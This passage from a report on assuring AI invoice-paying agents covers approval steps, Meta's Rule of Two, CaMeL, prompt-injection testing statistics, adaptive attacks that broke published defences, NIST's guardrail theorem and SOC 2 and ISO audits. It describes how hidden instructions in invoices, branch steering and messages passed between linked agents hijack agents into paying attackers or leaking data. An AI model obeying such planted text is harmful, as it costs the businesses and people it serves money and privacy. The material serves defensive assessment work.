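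An assessor can calculate this worst case from the configuration without running any attacks. The result depends on the assumptions, especially that the company approved the right alternatives. If the payment system can verify the current plan before the money is due, the loss in this model falls to zero.

### Human approval

Software can enforce an approval step by holding a payment until a named employee releases it. The assessor can check that the agent's account cannot release payments and that no other route bypasses the hold. These checks don't show whether the employee will notice a bad payment. The evidence for that is statistical, and a company could gather it by mixing known fakes into the queue and counting how many its staff reject.

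An assessor should check the approval screen as carefully as the rule. If the screen shows a summary written by the agent, a hijacked agent can give the reviewer false details about the payment. The screen should instead take the supplier's account and the order total directly from the company's databases. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

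*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequent approval requests cause "confirmation fatigue", in which users stop considering each request and approve by habit. Having someone approve every payment would also defeat much of the agent's purpose at 10,000 invoices a month. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests letting agents read low-risk data freely, asking for light confirmation of changes within the user's own workspace, and reserving multi-factor approval for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. That would spare many office assistants a lot of interruptions, but it would help the invoice agent less because its main job is paying people.

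A manufacturer would more likely require approval for payments above a certain amount, such as $5,000. An attacker who learns the threshold will ask for $4,900, perhaps several times. The company can add a daily limit on unapproved payments to any one supplier, and the assessor can test both limits at the payment system.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for deciding which combinations of capabilities need supervision. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

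- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable form of validation. A serious attack has to get hostile text in, reach something valuable and then produce an outside effect, so removing any one of these stops the attack.

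The invoice agent has all three properties. In Meta's example, an email assistant avoids untrustworthy input by reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a manufacturer can't rely on that when criminals take over suppliers' mailboxes. Without access to the supplier database, the agent couldn't match invoices to orders. The remaining option is to have the agent prepare payments for a person to release, which brings back the labour and the fatigue. Meta acknowledges that the rule won't suit some sought-after uses well, including background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

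To check compliance, an assessor would list what text can enter each session, what the agent can reach and what can leave. A new session has to start with an empty context. If the agent keeps notes from one session to the next, an instruction from Monday's invoice could still be in those notes when it makes payments on Tuesday.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since it treats a one-dollar payment and a million-dollar payment alike. It also does not address lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and other safeguards.

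### Tracking where data came from

Some agents can meet the need for validation with fewer interruptions by tracking where their data came from. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. It checks these labels before a consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues use a scheme, building on a Microsoft system called FIDES, in which a payment can go ahead automatically only if the decision to pay and the sensitive details both came from trusted data. Separate labels record who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

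The benefit is that people have to approve fewer actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of test tasks without human help. FIDES raised this to 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a version that knows the rules and takes them into account when planning, reached 59.1 percent. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop the attacks that reached them, so the results don't measure how well tired employees would do.

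Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. A user who vouches for an email listing ten chores gives one approval instead of ten. This would be risky for invoices, because an employee who vouches for a PDF also vouches for any text hidden in it, such as white text on a white page.

Strict tracking in accounts payable would send almost every invoice to a person, since the amount due comes from an outsider's document. The builder can avoid this by taking the amount from the company's purchase order and using the invoice only to find the right order. Some bills, such as those for electricity, have no purchase order, so this method would not work for them. An assessor would ask for the list of data sources and their labels, then follow one amount from its source to the payment. A source with the wrong label undermines everything that depends on it.

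### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers and others, presents CaMeL, which combines tracking with a stricter separation. One language model plans the work without seeing the documents, and a second model reads them. Willison had proposed a similar pair in 2023, but an attacker could still corrupt a detail that the second model passed along, such as an email address. CaMeL adds software that tracks such details and checks them before use.

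For the invoice agent it would work as follows:

1. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice if it matches an open order.
2. The planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program: read the file, extract the order number and total, look up the order and the supplier's account, compare the totals, pay.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs something from the invoice, it calls the second model, which can read the text but has no tools.
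4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before it pays, it checks a policy, for example that the account number must come from the supplier database.

A hidden instruction to email the payroll file would fail because the program contains no such step and the model that read the instruction cannot send email. To confirm this, the assessor would read the interpreter's code and the policies, check that no document text appears in the planning model's input, and compare the programs the agent writes for a clean invoice and a hostile one, which should perform the same steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises a similar comparison between an agent and a reference agent that runs the same plan with a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content.

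CaMeL has very good security results, but its usefulness results vary widely. Most of these results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's original completion rate there at 67 percent, but later tests found much lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate with GPT-4o-mini, less than half that of an undefended agent. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with four models on open-ended tasks that required the agent to change its plan along the way. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the models. Because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing, an assessor needs both the attack success rate and the task completion rate.

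Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The testers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to process the outputs without ever receiving them. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the loss, because they compare a defended agent that is not allowed to ask for help with an undefended one whose risky actions would need human approval in practice.

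Routine invoices suit CaMeL because the agent can plan the whole task in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of paying a named bill, where the agent reads the file and sends the money. An invoice that tells the agent to log in to a supplier's portal and fetch a one-time code is harder, and a company using CaMeL would probably leave it to staff. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explicitly recommends this kind of restriction, with designs that stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

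### False values and linked agents

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still act on false information. If an attacker who controls a real supplier's mailbox changes the total on a valid invoice from $4,800 to $48,000, the agent follows the right steps but pays the right supplier ten times the amount owed. The attacker may gain nothing if the money goes to the supplier's own account, but the manufacturer still has to recover the overpayment. A policy that compares the total with the purchase order would catch the change. Without a purchase order, the tracking software would show only that the total came from the invoice, so it would not reveal the change.

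This gap is wider for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, as an invoice agent might with old accounting software. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write out branches for what might appear on the screen, and kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. They also found an attack they call branch steering. The plan legitimately included dismissing cookie notices, and a fake one inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to an attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later system that restricts the destinations open to each branch. The system also asks the user for any security-critical value that no authorised source can supply, so it interrupts the user more often.

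Linking several protected agents creates the gap that the Future of Life Institute described to NIST. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three linked CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague over Slack. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In a larger test, attacks on linked agents succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL passed between agents in this way.

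The remedy is to send instructions and outside data through separate channels and have software reject any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. No attack in the test succeeded against this version. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, the assessor would therefore examine the format of the messages between them and try to pass a line from an invoice as an instruction.

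### What the published rules leave to the builder

None of the standards and guidance compared in the previous section requires the Rule of Two or a separation of planning from reading. The closest provisions are the UK code's rule on permissions and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls on sandboxing and agent boundaries, all voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum describes the restrictions but leaves deployers to weigh them against usability. These documents also don't set a payment threshold or specify which account changes need a second person. A builder can therefore define its agent's function as paying any account named on an invoice. If it assesses the risk and grants only the permissions that function requires, it satisfies the UK code's rule on permissions.

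## Testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent

A builder that lets its agent pay any account named on an invoice is relying on the model to ignore hidden instructions, so evidence that the model does this has to come from attack tests. The measured attack success rate depends on who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had and what counted as a success, so tests of the same agent can produce very different figures even when all are run in good faith.

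### The parts of a test

The tester first gives the invoice agent an ordinary job, such as paying an invoice if it matches an open order, in a copy of the company's systems where no real money moves. The tester then plants instructions somewhere an outsider could have written them, such as the hidden layer of a PDF, a line-item description or the supplier's covering email. The tester also defines the attacker's goal in advance, for instance a payment of any size to one particular account, to prevent arguments afterwards about whether odd behaviour counted as a hijack.

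After the run, a program searches the simulated payment system for a transfer to that account, because the agent's own summary may be false. Every run with such a transfer counts towards the attack success rate.

The tester separately checks whether the agent paid the right supplier the right amount, on both clean and hostile invoices. Without this check, an agent that abandoned every hostile invoice would get a perfect score, even though a criminal could exploit that behavior to delay the manufacturer's payments.

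*AgentDojo*, the benchmark used for most of CaMeL's results, generates its test cases by pairing users' tasks with attackers' goals. Its travel environment has 20 user tasks and 7 attacker goals, which makes 140 cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. Pairing produces many cases with little effort, but the 140 cases contain only seven attacker goals, and the tester may use the same style of attack in all of them.

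### From 11 to 81 percent

In January 2025 NIST published an experiment showing that an agent's measured resistance to hijacking can depend greatly on the choice of attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was one of the best at resisting the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, the strongest of which hijacked it 11 percent of the time. NIST staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

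The team wrote the new attacks for the office environment, but the attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments. A criminal may therefore not need to know much about a company's systems to hijack its agent.

Newer models have replaced this one, so 81 percent is not an estimate for agents on sale in December 2026. But a buyer in late 2024 who saw only the standard test would have believed the figure was 11 percent, and a buyer who sees only a standard test today could be underestimating the risk in the same way.

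NIST also examined the success rate for each of five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The mean was 57 percent, but the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program more often than that, and the data theft succeeded less often. For the invoice agent, an average over "send a pointless email" and "pay a stranger" would be close to meaningless, and a builder could lower it by adding goals that rarely succeed.

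### The contest in which every model failed

A public contest can draw on many more people to invent attacks than a government institute, whose staff have limited time. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, hijacking every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

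The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, covering agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each one, the participant controlled a single piece of outside content and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action close to its normal work. In one scenario, the participant had to make an agent that was sorting email mark an urgent contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left no trace of the attack in its final answer to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer for concealment. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also passed the concealment check. If the invoice agent pays a criminal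 and mentions the payment in its summary, the company still loses the money unless somebody reads the summary in time to stop the transfer.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for scoring. Dividing the successes by all attempts, as Dziemian and colleagues do, gives an overall success rate of 3.2 percent, while dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8 percent. A vendor and a tester who chose different denominators could therefore report rates that differ fourfold for the same results.

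Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Criminals normally know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the entire prize pool was smaller than the nearly $50,000 payment demanded in each email of the August 2026 invoice campaign, and an attacker with that much to gain might try harder than the contestants did.

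More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack, and with only 13 models, that correlation could easily be due to chance. NIST staff helped with the analysis, and in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they suggest using such comparisons to choose a model for an agent.

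Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by Reflection, the developer of a new American model. Reflection has also entered its model in a public Gray Swan challenge in which participants attack the harnesses of real agent products. Those results would be more useful to a buyer such as the manufacturer, which is buying a whole agent and not just the model inside it.

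### Defences that worked until somebody attacked them properly

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to extract forbidden content. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

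In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidates, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce the next batch. The attackers generally knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power, as is usually assumed in computer security. Two of the defences rely on extra instructions to the model, one marking which text to trust and the other repeating the user's request after the document. The attack success rate against them rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2 to 96 percent. PIGuard, the filter that blocked many legitimate tasks in the AutoDojo tests, did better than the other filters, but 71 percent of attacks still got past it.

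One defence, called MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the document. An automated search for attacks, given no information about MELON, beat it 76 percent of the time. When attackers knew how MELON worked, they wrote text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 percent. A certifier that doesn't tell its testers how a defence works may therefore overestimate how well it protects the agent.

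More than 500 people joined a contest against these defences. On a selected set of cases, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the human attackers, because only one of hundreds had to succeed. But the collective figure is the relevant one for a company that sells an agent, because the company faces every criminal who tries to attack it.

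All 12 defences depend in some way on how a model behaves. Nasr and colleagues did not attack a CaMeL-style agent or a payment system that refuses unlisted accounts, so their results are not evidence against either. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they examined more than half the time. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, draws on a study of 14 models to propose adaptive testing that isolates one variable at a time. This would help a buyer find out whether a poor score came from the model, the tools or where the tester hid the text.

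### Results for current models

Model developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but 97.13 percent of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect injection, the kind that matters for the invoice agent, was therefore 2.87 percent, hundreds of times the rate for direct injection. If the agent received 100 hostile invoices a month and failed at that rate, and nothing outside the model stopped the payments, the manufacturer would make about three wrongful payments a month.

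An older card, for Claude Opus 4.6, gives more detail. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A vendor could truthfully quote the coding result for an invoice agent that operates old accounting software through a graphical interface, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from it about that agent's risk.

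The broadest comparison of current models is *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor. It tests models on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with added attacks modelled on ones the company has seen in practice. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. The attacks succeeded 2.4 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor uses high success rates to advertise the benchmark, so it had good reason to choose attacks that work, although serious testers should do that anyway.

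The margins of error are wide, at plus or minus 2.2 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, which implies only about 200 runs per model. Most differences near the top of the table are too small to rank one model above another. But some differences between versions are far too large to be noise. Grok 4.7 scored 33.3 percent, little more than a third of the rate for Grok 4.5, so a result for an agent is of little use without the exact model version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, but a year later two of Google's models had the best rates on a different test.

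These results are all for models. Whatever the builder of the invoice agent adds to the model can raise or lower the rate, so the builder still has to test the finished product.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the builder does this with 5,000 hostile invoices and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, and every attempt is an independent draw from the same set of attacks, the chance of 5,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^5000. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

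*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 percent.

If the true hijack rate were above 0.06 percent, a test of this length would have less than a 5 percent chance of recording no hijacks, so 0.06 percent is the 95 percent upper confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Even a low success rate can add up to a substantial risk over many attacks. If *n* hostile invoices arrive and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 hostile invoices a month and a success rate of 0.06 percent, that chance is about 6 percent in a month and 51 percent in a year. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

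| Hostile invoices tested, none successful | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in a month (100 hostile invoices), at most | Chance in a year (1,200), at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6% | 51% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 11% |
| 358,000 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 1% |

To lower the yearly limit to 1 percent, the builder would need more failed attacks than the total number of attempts the contestants made on all 13 models.

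The limits may overstate the risk, since the true rate may be much lower than the test can show. They also depend on the number of hostile invoices, which no company knows. If only one arrived in a year, as the crude estimate from web pages suggested, the yearly risk would be no more than 0.06 percent, based on the same test. A manufacturer can't get the number by counting the hostile invoices it has caught, because that count leaves out the ones it missed, which matter most.

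The attempts also have to be independent. A tester might write 50 attacks and insert each into 100 different invoices. If each attack behaves the same way whichever supplier's logo is on the invoice, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the upper limit is about 6 percent instead of 0.06 percent. A buyer should therefore ask how many different attacks the tester used and who wrote them, as well as how many times the tester ran them.

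### Why an attacker doesn't draw at random

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent, and it overestimates how often attacks succeed in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99 percent in a hundred, but the actual figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. When NIST repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, while the formula would have predicted nearly 100.

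This is probably because some cases are easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy ones and rarely on the rest. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one invoice format in ten and never on the others. The first attempt would then succeed 10 percent of the time, and sending the same invoice a hundred times wouldn't improve the odds. If real attackers only repeated the same attack, the formula would overstate the danger.

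But an attacker whose invoice fails can change it, and such changes raised the attack success rate from 11 to 81 percent in NIST's experiment. The upper limit of 0.06 percent applies only to the set of attacks that the builder tested, and an adaptive attacker deliberately looks for attacks outside that set.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. In the contest, one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but a criminal who reuses a successful attack has roughly an even chance of succeeding again. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. One template, with minor changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

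If the agent is a commercial product, a criminal can also buy a subscription and practise on it, so the failed attempts need not reach the manufacturer's mailbox. At a true success rate of 0.06 percent, the first success would take about 1,700 attempts on average, even if the criminal learned nothing from the failures. That is not many for an automated search. The manufacturer would then receive one hostile invoice that is already known to work, but the calculation for 100 hostile invoices a month would still give it a 0.06 percent chance of success.

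A criminal can send the same invoice, with its hidden instructions, to every company that uses the agent, so the losses could happen at the same time. This is a particular problem for insurers, who would like losses to be independent when they set premiums.

### NIST's theorem about guardrails

Testing can't rule out a successful attack, and neither can guardrails, according to a mathematical proof that NIST announced on June 9, 2026. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, is that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against every hostile prompt. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

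The proof begins with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because putting a harmless sentence in front of an unacceptable prompt creates another one. A checker confirms a statement only when it receives a valid proof.

Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then work through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. Writing this program takes about log₂ *n* bits plus a fixed amount, which is less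 than *n* when *n* is large. The program would then be shorter than *n* bits but output a prompt that only programs longer than *n* bits can output. This is impossible, so when *n* is large the checker cannot confirm the statement for any unacceptable prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy seems to go further than the proof. The statements that the checker cannot confirm are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and they concern prompts the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to a policy that blocks every prompt, even though no hostile prompt can get past it. The stronger conclusion would require a further argument that a useful policy, which has to let most prompts through, must also let some hostile ones through.

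A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a tester could in principle try them all, but Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do so. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about programs is false, so the checker's failure to confirm it is unsurprising.

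The practical claim is still very plausible, though the evidence for it comes mostly from the experiments. People can phrase an instruction in an enormous number of ways, and in the experiments they found new ones whenever they tried. The theorem gives no success rate, no estimate of the resources an attack would need and, as Vassilev notes, no method for finding one.

It also doesn't show that every safeguard will fail. Vassilev counts approval workflows and limits on an agent's actions as guardrails. Yet a payment system that rejects any account not on file doesn't have to detect hostile text. It compares account numbers, so no wording in an invoice can make an unlisted account match.

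Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit that is easier to apply to agents. An agent writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each may run. If the rule forbids some action, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it performs that action. But no rulebook whose verdicts come with checkable evidence can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. To declare this program safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

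The result is about the worst case, and such cases were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. Pérez-Acle also shows two things a gatekeeper can still do. It can limit running time, which makes every rule checkable, although a checker that is always right may need almost all of that time. It can also stop trying to judge every program and keep a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. This gives up little in accounts payable, where the agent needs only a handful of programs.

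NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating safeguards against each one, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than the attacker has.

### What a pass mark would have to specify

A standard that required an attack success rate below 1 percent would mean very little without specifying the test, because a model's rate depends on how it is tested. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published rates: 0.5 percent in Gray Swan's contest, 2.5 percent when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on various models, and, on Gray Swan's benchmark, 4.7 percent for one strong attempt and 63 percent within a hundred attempts. Only the first is below 1 percent. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as a measure of security in real use.

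A usable pass mark would have to specify how many people or how much computing the attacker has, how long the attack lasts, what the attacker knows about the defences, and how many tries are allowed at each case. It would also need a minimum rate of task completion. The limit on successful attacks should apply to the top of the margin of error, so that a builder can't pass by running 20 easy attacks and reporting zero successes.

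A standard that allows no successful attacks can still misjudge agents. Suppose it requires 5,000 attempts without a success. A good agent with a true attack success rate of 0.01 percent would fail 39 percent of the time by chance. An agent with a rate of 0.06 percent would pass only 5 percent of the time, but if its builder could take the test ten times and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be 40 percent. The standard would therefore have to require builders to disclose every run.

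The right limit on the attack success rate also depends on how much money a successful attack loses. At 0.06 percent and 1,200 hostile invoices a year, the manufacturer should expect at most 0.72 wrongful payments a year. If the payment system caps each payment at $5,000, the expected annual loss is at most $3,600. With a $50,000 cap, it is at most $36,000, even though the agent's test score is the same. These figures hold only if attackers stay within the tested set of attacks, which they may not. It would make sense for a standard to set separate limits for different attacker goals and to allow a higher rate where ordinary software limits the damage.

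Because NIST aims to make attacks too expensive for attackers, a test could measure their cost instead. Testers would record the time and computing they needed to find the first working attack, and the agent would pass if these cost more than the attack could earn. Agents may be far from meeting this standard. Gray Swan's contest paid an average of less than $5 in prize money for each successful attack, although the participants' time was surely worth more than that. The standard would also be hard to keep up to date, because the cost of an attack falls whenever somebody publishes a better method or automated search becomes cheaper.

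None of the published standards and guidance from NIST, the UK government, OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance sets a maximum attack success rate, and the Alliance's matrix leaves the acceptance criteria to the builder. AIUC-1, the private standard for certifying agents, has its own test programme. A manufacturer that wants a limit today can write one into its contract, along with the attacks, the number of tries and the version of the agent it applies to.

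## Certificates for the organisation and its controls

Many purchasing departments ask software suppliers for familiar documents, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, instead of negotiating an attack success rate. The builder of the invoice agent probably already has one or two of these. They describe the company and its controls, and a builder can obtain any of them without an outside assessor testing the agent with a hostile invoice.

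### SOC 2

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how a company runs a system, using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to add. The most relevant addition for an invoice agent is processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, but many reports leave it out.

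A Type I report describes the controls on a single date. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during that time.

Suppose the builder requires a second engineer to approve any change to the agent's payment rules. For a Type I report dated March 31, the accountant would confirm that this approval step existed on that day. For a Type II report covering April to September, the accountant would sample the changes made in those months and check whether a second engineer approved each one. A Type II report lists the tests and their results, including any exceptions, so a buyer can learn more from that list than from the opinion at the front.

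A company chooses its own controls to meet the AICPA's SOC 2 criteria. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which are suggestions for what the controls might address. A company doesn't have to address every point, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Two builders with clean reports can therefore have quite different safeguards.

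None of the criteria mentions prompt injection. A builder can still write a control for it, such as a rule that no new version goes to customers until it has passed a test with 500 hostile invoices. The accountant would then check that the test took place before each release and that the builder held back any version that failed. But the accountant would not normally write new attacks to find out whether the 500 invoices were too easy.

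The builder can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the examination. If the model developer is one of the suppliers left out, the accountant won't have looked at how it tests or updates the model. The report also lists controls that the builder expects its customers to operate. If one of these is human review of every payment to a new account, and the manufacturer lets such payments through automatically, the accountant's opinion gives the manufacturer little assurance.

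A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but buyers usually want a new one every year. Between reports, a builder may send a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant has not checked that letter.

The current criteria date from 2017, with points of focus from 2022. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed updates, with comments due by mid-January. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to apply specifically to SOC 2 and to SOC 3, a shorter report for the public. Tevora, a security assessment firm, advises companies not to base major decisions on guesses about the new criteria. Meanwhile, a builder can fit AI risks into the existing criteria, as Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence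 Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind AIUC-1, on a separate certification for AI systems and agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. A certification body audits this management system and issues a certificate to the organisation.

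The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the builder's policies, risk assessment and list of controls to decide whether the builder is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the builder does what its documents describe. The builder has to correct any major failures before it can receive a certificate, and someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification audit before it expires.

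A buyer usually receives only the certificate, because the builder keeps the audit report. The certificate identifies the version of the builder's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the builder has chosen and its reasons for excluding others. A buyer should ask for this statement and check that the certificate's scope covers the team that makes the invoice agent, because a company could limit the scope to another product.

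ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets the rules for the certification bodies. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that it supplements an older standard for auditors of every kind of management system. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors must also have completed at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years. The certification body cannot outsource the audit.

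The standard also limits conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out a client's internal audit under the name "inspection". If a client refuses to show confidential material such as source code, the certification body has to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, it has to postpone the audit.

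An audit team leader must have taken part in at least three management system audits. Under a transitional rule that runs through 2027, audits of information security management can count in place of AI audits, so the leader may never have audited an AI management system. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, risk assessment, bias, data quality and, where applicable, information security, but ISO/IEC does not require anyone on it to have experience attacking AI systems.

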